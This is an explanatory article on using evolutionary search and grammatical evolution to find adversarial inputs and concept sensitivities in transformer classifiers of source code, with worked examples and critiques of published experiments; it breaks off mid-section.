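# Evolutionary search for testing transformer models of source code

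## What a code transformer is and how evolutionary search tests it

A code transformer is a neural network trained on source code that uses the transformer architecture, the design behind current language models. Software developers use these networks to flag functions that may contain a security vulnerability, find duplicated code and write programs. The networks' answers sometimes depend on features that don't affect what a program computes, such as variable names. Evolutionary search is one way to find these weaknesses. A search program makes many variants of a piece of code, runs the network on each, keeps the variants that moved the output furthest in a chosen direction, and makes new variants from those. *Searching for Quality* (Applis, Panichella and Marang, 2023) places the method within search-based software testing, a field whose researchers have used algorithms of this kind since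 the 1990s to generate test cases for ordinary software.

### From source code to a probability

A neural network computes with numbers, so the text of a program must first become a list of integers. A tokenizer starts by cutting the text into units called tokens. *Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code* (Kanade, Maniatis and colleagues, 2020) describes how this is done for CuBERT, a transformer trained on Python. The standard Python tokenizer separates keywords, operators and names, and adds special tokens for syntax that has no visible character, such as the end of an indented block. The training corpus contained 16 million different tokens, too many for a practical vocabulary, so a second step breaks them into about 50,000 recurring fragments, or subwords. The name `snake_case` might become `sna`, `ke`, `_`, `ca` and `se`. Other models split names differently. *Natural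 Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of `index2dict`, which becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. Each fragment has a number in the vocabulary, and the sequence of these numbers is the network's input.

A compiler treats the name of a local variable as an arbitrary label, so any other unused name would work as well. But renaming the variable changes the integers the network receives as input, and if the new name splits into more tokens than the old one, every later token also moves to a new position.

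The network next replaces each integer with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The results pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in CuBERT. Each layer starts with an operation called self-attention, for which Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, write out the standard formula. The layer multiplies the token vectors by three learned matrices, which yields three new matrices Q, K and V, and then computes

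softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of one row of K. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a token's new vector is the average of the rows of V under those weights. The vector for a variable at the place where the program uses it can thereby take in information from the line that assigned its value. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process.

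Developers train these networks in two stages. In pre-training, they hide a fraction of the tokens in a very large body of code, often 15 per cent, and adjust the network's weights until it predicts the hidden tokens well from the context on both sides. Nobody has to label the code, because the hidden tokens are the correct answers. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, labelled collection for one task. Ferretti and Saletta (2022), in *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, note that pre-training takes most of the computation, and one pre-trained network can then serve many tasks. One of CuBERT's tasks is variable misuse, the error of writing one variable where another belongs. Kanade and colleagues made the faulty examples by replacing one use of a variable in a real function with another variable defined in the same function, which gave them a training set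 of 700,708 correct and faulty functions.

A two-class classifier has to reduce hundreds of token vectors to a single verdict. Its developers place a special marker at the start of every input and use the marker's final vector as a summary of the whole function. A last small layer converts that vector into two scores, z₀ and z₁, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, so that the probability of the positive class is

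p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁).

In *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers*, Saletta and Ferretti treat a probability above 0.5 as a positive answer and one of 0.5 or less as negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer changes. If a function's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.55, it keeps its label but is much closer to the boundary. An evolutionary search depends on measuring such changes.

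### The models of 2020 and the models of today

Most of the early experiments tested classifiers fine-tuned from one of three networks, all published in 2020. CuBERT was trained on 7.4 million Python files. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a network of the same name, which has 125 million parameters and was trained on functions in six programming languages, about 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. GraphCodeBERT, by Guo and colleagues, also takes as input a graph of the program's data flow, which records where each variable's value comes from.

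The models in these experiments differ from those programmers now use to write code. A model like CuBERT fills gaps using the text before and after them, and here it is used to classify code. A code-writing model predicts the next token from the preceding ones, and repeats this step to produce whole programs. GitHub Copilot, the subject of *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021), was an early product of this type and recommended complete functions based on a description and the existing code. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on testing code models, puts general-purpose language models in a further category, since these often have billions of parameters and perform many tasks without fine-tuning. A search can directly use the single probability a classifier returns, but a code-writing model outputs another program, whose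 quality the tester has to measure. A weakness in a fine-tuned CodeBERT is strictly evidence about that classifier only, and experiments are needed to find out whether a far larger model shares it.

### Testing without a human label

Developers usually evaluate a classifier by its accuracy on a fixed test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Ferretti and Saletta object that accuracy measures how often a model is right but gives no insight into what its decisions are based on. Suppose that most of the vulnerable functions in one software project happen to handle a variable called `buf`. A classifier that had learned to react to the name would do well on a test set drawn from the same project, and its accuracy would not distinguish it from a classifier that had learned something about memory errors. A test set also contains each function written in only one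 way, so it doesn't measure how the classifier handles the many other ways a programmer could have written the same function.

Writing more test cases would help, but someone has to work out the correct answer for each one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by checking a relation between two outputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. Asgari and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that sin(x) and sin(π − x) are equal, so a program that returns different values for the two has a fault.

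For code, the corresponding relation comes from a behaviour-preserving change, an edit that does not alter what the program computes. Examples include consistently renaming a local variable and rewriting a `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop. If the original function contained a vulnerability, so does the rewritten one. When a classifier gives the two versions different labels, at least one label must be wrong, and the tester knows this without examining the function. If the original label was correct, the altered function is an adversarial example, an altered input that the model gets wrong although the correct answer has not changed. A classifier can still pass the test by giving both versions the same wrong label.

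The edit must leave the correct answer unchanged, and preserving the program's behaviour does not guarantee this for every task. In authorship attribution, where a classifier names the programmer who wrote a file, naming habits are legitimate evidence, so a changed answer after renaming is a much weaker sign of a fault. For other tasks, requiring the same behaviour is too strict. Asgari and colleagues mention type inference, in which a model predicts the type of a variable. Replacing one integer in the program with another changes the program's behaviour but leaves the correct type the same.

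### One generation of an evolutionary search

If a function has five local variables, and each can keep its name or take one of 30 permitted new ones, the function has up to 31⁵ versions, or about 28.6 million. That is too many to run a network on for every function in a test set. Eiben and Smith, two computer scientists, classify evolutionary algorithms as generate-and-test methods. An evolutionary algorithm proposes candidates, measures them, and uses the measurements to decide what to propose next.

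A classifier might correctly label a function with three local variables, a, b and c, as vulnerable with a probability of 0.90. The search starts from a population of candidate test programs, called individuals. Each can be stored as a short encoded form, the genotype, instead of as full text. Here the genotype can be the list of the three variable names. Yang and colleagues start with one individual per variable and change a single name in each, which here might give (x, b, c), (a, y, c) and (a, b, z).

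The search then computes the fitness of every individual, the number it uses to rank them. It writes out the program for each genotype, runs the classifier on it, and subtracts the new probability of the correct label from the old one. If (x, b, c) lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.82, its fitness is 0.08.

Selection determines which individuals become parents. Applis and colleagues use a tournament, in which the algorithm draws four individuals at random and picks the fittest. A weak individual can still win if the other three are weaker. This is deliberate, because a new name that has little effect by itself may matter in combination with another.

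Crossover makes a new individual from parts of two parents. With a cut after the second position, the parents (x, b, c) and (a, b, z) produce (x, b, z), which combines two changes that arose separately. Mutation randomly alters one individual, for example by replacing x with another permitted name. Yang and colleagues produce 64 children in each generation, making each child by crossover with a probability of 0.7 and by mutation otherwise.

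Replacement then forms the next generation. In Yang and colleagues' version, the children join the existing population and the algorithm discards the least fit individuals until the population is back to its former size, so a good individual stays until enough better ones displace it. The cycle repeats until the search reaches its goal, which here is a probability of 0.5 or less for the correct label, or uses up its budget.

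Some of the studies leave out crossover and use what they call an evolution strategy. Saletta and Ferretti use the (µ + λ) form, which keeps the µ best individuals and makes λ/µ mutated copies of each. With µ = 10 and λ = 40, each of the 10 survivors has four offspring, so the next generation has 50 members.

All of these procedures rely on chance, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently, and an unsuccessful run does not prove that there was nothing to find.

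### The task in formal terms

Applis and colleagues give a definition general enough to cover most of this work. Let X be a trained model that takes a program P and returns an outcome. Let F = {f₁, …, fₙ} be a set of permitted changes, each of which preserves behaviour, so that fᵢ(P) ≡ P for every i. Let m(X, P) be a real number that measures the model's performance on P. The task is to find a program P′, obtained by applying changes from F to P, that solves

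maximise |m(X, P′) − m(X, P)| subject to P′ ≡ P.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so the search relies on F instead of verifying the constraint. If each change in F preserves behaviour, any sequence of them does too, and the guarantee therefore depends on implementing each change correctly. Even renaming, the simplest change, needs some care. Yang and colleagues rename only local variables, and only to valid names that occur nowhere else in the code.

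Because the formula takes an absolute value, a change that improves the model's performance scores as high as one that damages it equally. A tester who wants failures will prefer the signed difference, as in the example with three variables. Some experiments do not start from a given P. Saletta and Ferretti evolve whole Python functions from the rules of a grammar and steer the probability towards 0, 1 or 0.5. These functions have no original to be equivalent to and usually no correct label, so this kind of search maps the classifier's behaviour but does not by itself establish an error.

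Random testing uses the same permitted changes but picks the changes and where to apply them at random, without using earlier outputs to guide later choices. It is easy to set up and is the natural baseline for any guided search.

In black-box testing, the tester can only submit inputs and read the model's outputs, typically a label and the model's confidence in it. Anyone who uses a model through a remote service has the same access.

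In white-box testing, the tester can also read the model's weights and internal activity and compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each number inside the model changes. An evolutionary search needs only a score for each individual, so it works with black-box access, but a tester with white-box access can also compute that score from the model's internals.

Gradients make it easy to produce adversarial examples for image classifiers. A tester changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and the result is still an image. This doesn't work on code, because there is no token halfway between `+` and `-`, and two tokens with neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary may be unrelated. A tester can follow a gradient in the network's internal vector space, but Saletta and Ferretti explain that this yields only the vector of an adversarial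 example, and the tester would still have to find source code that corresponds to it. The nearest real token may break the syntax or change what the program does. Some methods still use gradients to suggest which token to replace. An evolutionary search avoids the problem by changing the code directly and observing the effect on the model's output.

### What the tester has to decide

The definition does not specify what the search evolves. Evolving a list of variable names keeps every individual close to a real program but tests for only one kind of weakness. Evolving a list of several kinds of edits tests for more, but the code may look less and less like what a developer would write. Generating programs from a grammar gives the search the most freedom, but those programs usually come without a correct label.

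A fitness score based on the model's probability rewards small steps towards the decision boundary. If the model returns only a label, every individual has the same fitness until one of them changes that label. Selection then has no basis for preferring one individual to another, and the search is little better than random testing unless another graded measure replaces the probability.

Evolutionary search can require many queries, each of which is one run of the tested model on one input. Yang and colleagues allow five generations per variable in the function, with a minimum of ten generations. For a function with four variables, that means up to 20 generations of 64 children, or 1,280 queries, not counting the initial population. The owner of a remote model may charge for queries, limit them, or grow suspicious of a user who sends thousands of near-identical functions.

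The budget also affects the success rate, the figure that most studies report. This is the share of inputs for which the search finds an adversarial example, normally counting only inputs the model first got right. If a classifier labels 640 of 1,000 functions correctly and the search finds adversarial examples for 320 of these, the success rate is 320 out of 640, or 50 per cent. A larger budget can raise the success rate but not lower it, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many queries the search was allowed.

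A comparison between two searches is fair when both have the same budget and the same permitted changes. If one can choose from a longer list of names, a difference in success rate may come from the list rather than the search. Every such comparison should also include random testing under the same conditions. Without it, a tester cannot know whether selection helped or whether the model was so fragile that almost any change would have succeeded.

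## Generating test programs from a grammar

The grammar of a programming language is a list of rules for building programs. A search that builds every candidate program from those rules never queries the model with code that fails to parse. Grammatical evolution, which dates from 1998, uses evolutionary search to choose which rules to apply. O'Neill and Ryan, who developed the method, point out that it can write programs in any language because the grammar is an input to the algorithm.

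### Decoding a genotype by hand

A grammar has two kinds of symbol. Terminals are pieces of finished program text, such as `+` or `x`. Nonterminals are placeholders, and each comes with one or more rules for replacing it. Saletta, in *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*, a doctoral thesis, explains the method with a small grammar for arithmetic. With `/` for division and the rules numbered from 0, it is:

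- expr becomes (0) expr op expr, or (1) var
- op becomes (0) `+`, (1) `-`, (2) `*`, or (3) `/`
- var becomes (0) `x`, (1) `y`, or (2) `z`

In the original grammatical evolution, the genotype is a single list of integers, which *Probabilistic Grammatical Evolution* (2021) describes as random values from 0 to 255. Decoding starts with expr and always replaces the leftmost nonterminal. To choose a rule, the algorithm divides the next unused integer by the number of rules available for that nonterminal and applies the rule whose number equals the remainder. Saletta gives the genotype 14 7 5 12 3 9 as an example.

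| Integer | Nonterminal to replace | Rules available | Remainder | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | expr | 2 | 0 | expr op expr |
| 7 | expr | 2 | 1 | var op expr |
| 5 | var | 3 | 2 | z op expr |
| 12 | op | 4 | 0 | z + expr |
| 3 | expr | 2 | 1 | z + var |
| 9 | var | 3 | 0 | z + x |

If the integers run out while a nonterminal remains, the algorithm reuses the list from the start, which is called wrapping. Some genotypes would wrap forever, so the algorithm abandons the mapping after a set number of wraps. For example, a list of zeros always selects rule 0 for expr, which replaces one expr with two.

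### Redundancy, locality and the dynamic structured form

Many genotypes can decode to the same program, a property known as redundancy. Replacing 14 with 16 in the example has no effect, because both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 2. Of the integers from 0 to 255, 128 make each of the three expr choices, 64 select `+`, 85 select `z` and 86 select `x`. Multiplying the counts for all six choices gives about 980 billion six-integer genotypes that decode to `z + x`.

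Some mutations are silent, meaning they leave the program unchanged. O'Neill and Ryan presented this as a strength borrowed from DNA, but later researchers mostly saw it as waste. Ingelse (2022), in *Evo 2022*, cites a finding that 90 per cent of mutations are silent.

The mutations that do change the program often change it too much. Changing the first integer of the example from 14 to 15 selects var instead of expr op expr. The next integer, 7, then selects `y`, and the whole program is `y`, with four integers left over. Changing the second integer from 7 to 8 instead inserts an extra expr op expr on the left, so every later integer applies to a different nonterminal, and the result after one wrap is `x / z + x`. A representation has high locality if small changes to the genotype make small changes to the program, so this one has low locality. Selection is of little use when offspring don't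 resemble their parents, and Ingelse notes that grammatical evolution can then perform much like random search.

Structured grammatical evolution addresses both problems by giving each nonterminal its own list of integers. *Towards the Evolution of Multi-Layered Neural Networks* (2017) explains that each integer is the number of a rule, so the algorithm doesn't need to take a remainder, which removes the redundancy this caused. Each integer also always belongs to the same nonterminal, whatever changes elsewhere in the genotype. However, each list must be long enough for the largest program the grammar allows. The dynamic version, DSGE, lets the lists grow as a program needs them.

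In DSGE the expression z + x has the genotype

expr: [0, 1, 1]  op: [0]  var: [2, 0]

Decoding again works from left to right, but takes each integer from the list for the nonterminal it is replacing. The first entry for expr gives expr op expr, and the second turns the left expr into var. The first entry for var gives `z`, the entry for op gives `+`, and the remaining entries for expr and var give `x`. Changing the op entry to 1 changes only the operator, producing `z - x`. If a mutation requires more entries than a list holds, the algorithm adds randomly chosen rules. Crossover exchanges whole lists, so a child might take its expr and op lists from one parent and its var list from the other.

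DSGE does not fully solve the locality problem. Changing the first expr entry from 0 to 1 still cuts the program down to `z`, because that choice determines the structure of everything below it. According to *Modular Grammatical Evolution for the Generation of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), the fixed and dynamic versions have similar locality, so the growing lists save space but do not make the effects of mutations smaller. Ingelse instead favours evolving the tree of rule choices directly, without a separate list of integers.

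DSGE also lets an experimenter measure how a classifier responds to one kind of change alone. It keeps all of a program's variable names in one list and all its arithmetic operators in another, so the experimenter can mutate one list while locking the others.

### Evolving functions towards a chosen probability

Saletta and Ferretti used DSGE in 2022 to study three classifiers fine-tuned from CuBERT. One detects variable misuse, one wrong binary operators, and one swapped operands, such as `b - a` where the programmer meant `a - b`. Kanade and colleagues, who trained them, report accuracies of about 95, 92 and 93 per cent respectively on held-out functions from real projects.

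The grammar covers a very small part of Python. Every program is a function with the parameters x and y, and its body can contain assignments, integer operations, `if`, `if`-`else`, `while` and `return`. Saletta and Ferretti kept the grammar this simple so that the results would be readable, and they did not require the programs to run or make sense.

The fitness was the classifier's output probability, p, though it can also come from the network's internal layers, as in later work by the same researchers. They ran the search on each classifier with three goals, which were to maximise p, to minimise p, and to minimise its distance from the decision boundary, |0.5 − p|. They repeated each of the nine combinations of classifier and goal ten times. Each run had a population of 50 and lasted 50 generations, so it needed at most 2,500 queries. It used tournaments of three individuals, a crossover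 probability of 0.9 and a mutation probability of 0.1. The ten best individuals, the elite, passed unchanged into the next generation. A limit of 25 levels on the tree of rule choices kept the programs from growing indefinitely. The whole experiment needed at most 225,000 queries and ran on a single desktop graphics card.

Saletta and Ferretti report that the search always reached its goal. Reaching a probability near 0.5 generally took more generations than reaching one near 0 or 1. The search took longer for swapped operands than for variable misuse, and programs with a probability near 0 were longer than those with a probability near 1. They do not state which answer the classifiers count as positive, but Kanade and colleagues call faulty functions the negative examples. If a low probability means a fault, programs near 0 may be longer because a longer function has more places where something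 could be wrong.

### Mutating programs near the decision boundary

A program for which a classifier outputs a probability near 0.5 is a useful starting point, because the output can move a long way in either direction. For each classifier, Saletta and Ferretti took ten such programs and made ten mutated copies, or neighbours, of each. They mutated one group of lists at a time, changing each entry with a probability of 0.5. The groups were variable names alone, arithmetic operators alone, and variable names, integers, arithmetic operators and comparison operators together. These mutations change the program's tokens but not its structure.

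One of the starting programs, with comments added here, was:

```python
def sub_xy(x, y):
    y = y + 6          # has no effect on the result
    while y != y:      # never true for an integer
        x = 6 - 5
        return 5
    while 9 <= x:
        return 4 - x   # the only value ever returned
        while y != y:  # nothing from here on can run
            while 6 == 7:
                return 9
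        if 4 >= y:     # also unreachable
            while y >= x:
                while y == x:
                    return 5 + 5
```

For integer arguments, the function returns 4 − x if x is at least 9, and otherwise returns nothing. Its probability was 0.49.

Saletta and Ferretti show three of its neighbours. With only variable names open, 7 of the 14 names changed. The first line became `div_ = rem_ + 6`. The function never defines `rem_`, so Python would raise an error there unless the surrounding file supplied that name. With only arithmetic operators open, `6 - 5` became `6 % 5` and `5 + 5` became `5 ** 5`. With all four lists open, 17 of the 37 names, numbers and operators changed.

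The outputs for the neighbours ranged from 0.0014 to 0.6485, and the smallest shift from 0.49 was almost 0.16. The operator neighbour computes the same function as the original because both of its changes are in code that never runs, yet the classifier's output shifted by at least that much.

These are the average changes in output over all the neighbours, regardless of direction:

| Open to mutation | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
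|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 0.445 | 0.274 | 0.146 |
| Arithmetic operators | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.259 |
| Names, integers and both kinds of operator | 0.470 | 0.379 | 0.335 |

The variable-misuse and swapped-operand classifiers reacted more to changes in names than to changes in arithmetic operators, and the wrong-operator classifier did the opposite, which fits what each was trained to detect. But the averages do not measure the effect of a single change. `sub_xy` contains 14 names and four arithmetic operators, so a mutation probability of 0.5 changes about seven names but only about two operators. If the other starting programs were similar, part of the large figure for names comes from the larger number of edits. The wrong-operator result is more convincing because that classifier reacted more strongly to what were probably fewer changes. Each classifier also had its own ten starting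 programs, so differences between classifiers may partly reflect differences between programs. Saletta and Ferretti give no measure of spread around the averages.

### Whether the search was needed

Saletta and Ferretti do not compare their search with random search, which here would mean drawing 2,500 programs at random from the same grammar and keeping the best. Every run succeeded, but without this comparison it is hard to tell how much selection contributed.

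The neighbours offer some indirect evidence, because mutation produced them without any selection. An output that starts at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, and the average move for the variable-misuse classifier with all four lists open was 0.470. At most about one neighbour in eight can therefore have stayed between 0.25 and 0.75, and the rest landed nearer to 0 or 1. So programs with extreme outputs are probably common in this grammar, and random sampling might find them quickly.

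The evidence is incomplete. The averages ignore direction, so most of the neighbours could have gone to the same extreme, leaving the other one rare. The neighbours were also copies of evolved programs, and fresh random programs might behave differently. Still, the evidence suggests that a probability near 0.5 is a harder target, which agrees with the extra generations it took. If selection made a real difference in this experiment, it was most likely for this target, so a random baseline for it alone would have been valuable.

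### Five steps away from the boundary

Saletta and Ferretti then used an evolution strategy to guide the mutations, either to maximise or to minimise the output. They started again from programs for which the output was near 0.5 and ran the strategy for up to five steps. At each step, the algorithm kept the three best programs and made four mutated copies of each, for 12 offspring. It could change operands, integers, variable names, arithmetic operators and comparison operators. An operand, which the grammar calls an atom, can be a name or a number.

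The mutations were much smaller than before. Each list had a one-in-five chance of mutating, and a mutation changed only one entry. A copy therefore contained one change on average, although about a third would contain none.

The published example starts from a function that sets `w = 2` and `z = 3` and then computes `x = z - y`. The successful path changes one token at a time, to `x = z - x`, then `x = z + x`, then `y = z + x`. The probabilities along this path, in the order the figure shows them, are 0.4825, 0.0078, 0.0042 and 0.0018. Nearly all of the drop comes from the first step, which replaces `y` with `x`. Three other programs in the figure, ending in `x = z - 2`, `x = 2 - x` and `x = z - w`, scored between 0.98 and 0.998. The caption does not name the classifier.

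Over all these experiments, the average changes were:

| Element mutated | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | 0.273 | 0.173 | 0.052 |
| Integer | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Variable name | 0.352 | 0.225 | 0.085 |
| Arithmetic operator | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Comparison operator | 0.223 | 0.020 | 0.202 |

Saletta and Ferretti consider it reasonable that variable names matter most to the variable-misuse classifier, and that integers mostly had little effect on the classifications. The observation about integers holds less well for the variable-misuse classifier than for the other two. Changing an integer moved that classifier's output by 0.148 on average, although an integer cannot be a misused variable.

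They were more surprised by the wrong-operator classifier, which reacted over three times as strongly to comparison operators (0.202) as to arithmetic ones (0.062). They suggest that this may point to a bias in its training. The training examples offer a more ordinary explanation. Kanade and colleagues created faulty functions by replacing one operator with another from the same group, and comparison operators such as `==`, `<` and `>=` form one of the groups. The classifier was therefore trained on wrong comparisons labelled as faults, and reacting to them is part of its task. The comparison group has eight operators, while the arithmetic group has five and lacks the power operator `**`. The evolved programs contain `**`, but the training examples included no faults made by inserting it.

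The two experiments gave different results for arithmetic operators. Among the neighbours, changing arithmetic operators moved the same classifier's output by 0.259, more than changing names did. In the evolution strategy, it moved the output less than changing names did. Selection may account for some of this difference. Once the classifier's output for a program is close to 0 or 1, mutations that push it further in the same direction can hardly move it, so an element that happens to change late in a run will appear unimportant. The starting programs may also have contained few arithmetic operators.

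The lowest figure in the table, 0.020 for the swapped-operand classifier and comparison operators, is arguably stranger than the one Saletta and Ferretti single out. Kanade and colleagues included comparisons in their swapped-operand examples. Swapping the operands of `a < b` gives `b < a`, which means the same as `a > b`, so changing `<` to `>` has the same effect as the fault this classifier is supposed to detect. Yet its output barely changed. The classifier may have learned to use the order of the names and ignore the direction of the comparison, but the experiment did not test this.

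### Sensitivity without a correct label

The experiments show that changing one or a few tokens can greatly change these classifiers' outputs, at least on small artificial functions. It is harder to say whether any of those output changes was a mistake, because the programs have no settled label.

The seven short functions in the evolution-strategy example show the difficulty. Each assigns a few local variables and returns nothing, so all seven behave identically for integer arguments, yet their probabilities range from 0.0018 to over 0.99. This doesn't prove that the classifier made an error, because its task is to detect variable misuse, wrong operators and swapped operands, which are differences between what a programmer wrote and what the programmer meant. Two functions can behave identically while only one of them contains such a mistake. The name `sub_xy` suggests that the programmer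 meant to subtract x and y, which none of the seven functions does, but a grammar generated the name, so there is no programmer's intention to compare the code with.

In the training data, a function's label depended on whether someone had replaced a variable in it. If `x = z - y` were the original, then `x = z - x` would be a variable-misuse fault of the kind Kanade and colleagues' procedure produces, and a classifier would be right to change its answer. The labels would be reversed if `x = z - x` were the original. An evolved program has no such history, so there is no way to tell which version should be labelled faulty.

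Unlike consistent renaming, Saletta and Ferretti's mutation changes each occurrence of a variable name independently, which is how variable-misuse faults come about. It can also introduce names that the function never defines, like `rem_` in the neighbour of `sub_xy`. A reader who saw that line in a real file, with no definition of `rem_`, would say that it used the wrong variable. The figure of 0.445 for the variable-misuse classifier may therefore include many cases where the classifier was right to change its answer. It may also include changes caused by unfamiliar input, since Kanade and colleagues made their faults only with variables defined in the same function. The average does not separate these cases. The figure of 0.259 for arithmetic operators and the wrong-operator classifier has the same problem, because the training faults for that task were also made by replacing operators.

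Saletta and Ferretti acknowledge that the correct answer is hard to establish for programs with no set purpose, and say that they did not aim to produce adversarial examples. Later in the paper, however, they write that the permitted changes guaranteed that a program's true class stayed the same, and conclude that the method can find adversarial examples where the correct answer is known. The guarantee does not hold for the changes just described. The conclusion is still plausible for other edits, such as changing an integer while testing for variable misuse, which should not change the correct answer in most functions.

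To test that, a researcher would have to start with a real function whose label is known and allow only edits that cannot change the label. Saletta's thesis also describes experiments like this, which used grammatical evolution to generate code and inserted it into existing C functions where it could never run.

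## Steering the search by concepts found inside the network

Mutating one kind of token at a time shows which tokens a classifier reacts to. A tester may also want to know whether it reacts to a larger property of a program, such as its number of branches, or to something a human reviewer would look for. For example, a person checking Java code for division by zero would pay attention to casts like `(int) 0.4`, which drops the decimals and gives 0, so dividing an integer by the result raises an error. A tester could test whether a classifier trained on the same task also reacts to these casts.

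One approach is to locate a concept in the network's internal activity, then evolve programs that make its signal strong or weak. This requires white-box access but no gradients.

### Concept activation vectors

The idea comes from image recognition. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which can measure, for example, how much the concept "striped" contributes to a network's recognition of zebras.

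The tester defines the concept with examples, here pictures of striped things, and collects random pictures for contrast. The network processes both sets, and the tester records one layer's activations, the numbers its neurons output. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear classifier then fits a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between the two sets of points. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept's side.

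The next step is to find out how the network's score for "zebra" responds when the activations for a zebra picture shift slightly in the direction of v. If f(x) stands for the layer's activations for picture x, and h for the function that computes the zebra score from them, the rate of change is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

A positive S(x) means that a little more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so it does not measure the size of the effect. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study of attacks on concept-based explanations, describes a version that averages S(x) instead.

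Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will produce a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

### Moving the method to code

In *Towards the evolutionary assessment of neural transformers trained on source code*, Saletta and Ferretti (2022) applied a similar approach to single neurons in a vulnerability detector. A neuron can serve as a concept detector if the tester sets a threshold and splits programs by whether the neuron's activation exceeds it. Their later paper, *Exploring Neural Dynamics in Source Code Processing Domain*, ranks neurons by how well they sort programs this way. However, a network may spread a concept over many neurons, and then no threshold on a single neuron would detect it. In the extended version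 of the 2022 study, Ferretti and Saletta used whole layers and added the numerical results discussed below.

They fine-tuned two classifiers from a CuBERT network pre-trained on Java. One detects division by zero and the other detects memory allocation with an excessive size. These flaws have the numbers CWE-369 and CWE-789 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The flawed examples came from the Juliet Test Suite, a labelled collection of test programs developed by the US National Security Agency. Ferretti and Saletta kept only functions that contained the whole flaw and fitted into 512 tokens. For the safe examples, they used the suite's non-flawed functions from every category except CWE-369 and CWE-789. (The paper calls these "potential positive instances", evidently a slip for negative.)

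They tested four concepts:

- the function contains a cast to an integer
- it contains at least 12 square brackets, a sign of many array accesses
- its cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of branches, loops and conditions, is above 10
- it takes an array as an argument and returns an array

They expected the first two to be relevant to the flaws and the other two to be unrelated. A fifth "concept", made of random labels, served as a control.

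### Fitting the separators

Each of CuBERT's 24 layers ends with 1,024 neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for every one of the 512 token positions. Joined end to end, a layer's outputs form a list of 524,288 numbers, which can be written as a vector a. For every concept and layer, Ferretti and Saletta fitted a linear support vector classifier, a method that looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin between two groups of points. Its decision function has the form

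d(a) = w · a + b.

The result is positive on the concept's side of the hyperplane and negative on the other, and its size is proportional to the distance from the hyperplane.

Averaged over ten runs, the accuracy of the separators for cyclomatic complexity was about 91 per cent in every layer. For casts, it varied between 80 and 90 per cent across layers. With random labels, it stayed around 50 per cent.

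The random labels are a useful check because a hyperplane in 524,288 dimensions can almost always split two thousand points perfectly, whatever their labels. If the accuracies had been measured on the functions used to fit the separators, random labels should also have scored close to 100 per cent. They scored 50 per cent, which suggests that the accuracies were measured on other functions and that the separators for the real concepts found a genuine pattern. Ferretti and Saletta added this control after a peer reviewer asked for more baselines.

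The control does not show that the network learned the concepts in training. A function with many branches usually fills more of the 512 positions, so a separator might recognise high complexity from length alone. That would explain why it was equally accurate in every layer. A cast is already visible in the input tokens. Fitting the same separators to an untrained network would show how much training contributed, but the study did not do this.

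The paper also gives two sample sizes for the separators, 200 functions (half of them with the concept) in the description of the method and 2,000 in the results. Saletta's thesis repeats both numbers. The larger sample may have served only to measure accuracy, in which case the separators that later guided the search were fitted to just 200 functions.

### Measuring sensitivity by counting

For each concept, Ferretti and Saletta chose the layer with the most accurate separating hyperplane. They took 100 functions labelled vulnerable that the classifier also predicted to be vulnerable, and measured the share that fell on the concept's side of the hyperplane. They call this share the classifier's sensitivity to the concept.

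| Concept | Excessive allocation (CWE-789) | Division by zero (CWE-369) |
|---|---|---|
| Cast to integer | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| At least 12 square brackets | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Cyclomatic complexity above 10 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Array in, array out | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Random labels | 0.49 | 0.51 |

They conclude that a cast has a much stronger positive effect on the decision than taking and returning arrays. But the count measures how common a concept is among vulnerable functions, not its effect on the classifier. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂. The first is positive whenever the function contains a cast, and the classifier's score is a₂. The concept vector is then (1, 0) and the gradient of the score is (0, 1), so S(x) = 0 and casts have no influence on the score. Yet if all 100 vulnerable functions contain a cast, the count gives a sensitivity of 1.0.

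The shares are also hard to interpret without the corresponding figures for safe functions. A share of 0.26 would be high if 5 per cent of safe functions took and returned arrays, but low if half did.

Kim and colleagues' original measure would have avoided these problems. TCAV doesn't require turning a gradient back into source code, which is the usual difficulty with gradients. It uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to an internal layer, and CuBERT provides both the output and the layer.

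### Evolving programs with a strong or weak signal

The second measure does use the classifier's answers. Ferretti and Saletta generated Java functions with DSGE, the form of grammatical evolution they had used on Python. As the fitness, they used d, computed from the chosen layer's activations.

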